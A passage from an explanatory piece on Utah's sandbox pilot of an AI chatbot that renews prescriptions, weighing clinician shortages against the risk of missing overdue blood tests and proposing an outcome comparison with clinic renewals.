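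By July, Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted. It was apparently still running in October, when Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, described regulators as using it to ease severe shortages of clinicians. The shortage is a serious argument for the pilot, since a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets. But a renewal also gives someone a chance to notice that a blood test is overdue. A patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well and answer every question truthfully, and the chatbot could then renew a drug that has become harmful. Utah could require a recent test result for such drugs. Agreement between the chatbot and a reviewing physician can't reveal a problem that neither checked for, so to find out whether the pilot helps, the state would also need to compare missed doses and hospital admissions among the pilot's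 patients with those of similar people who renew through a clinic.
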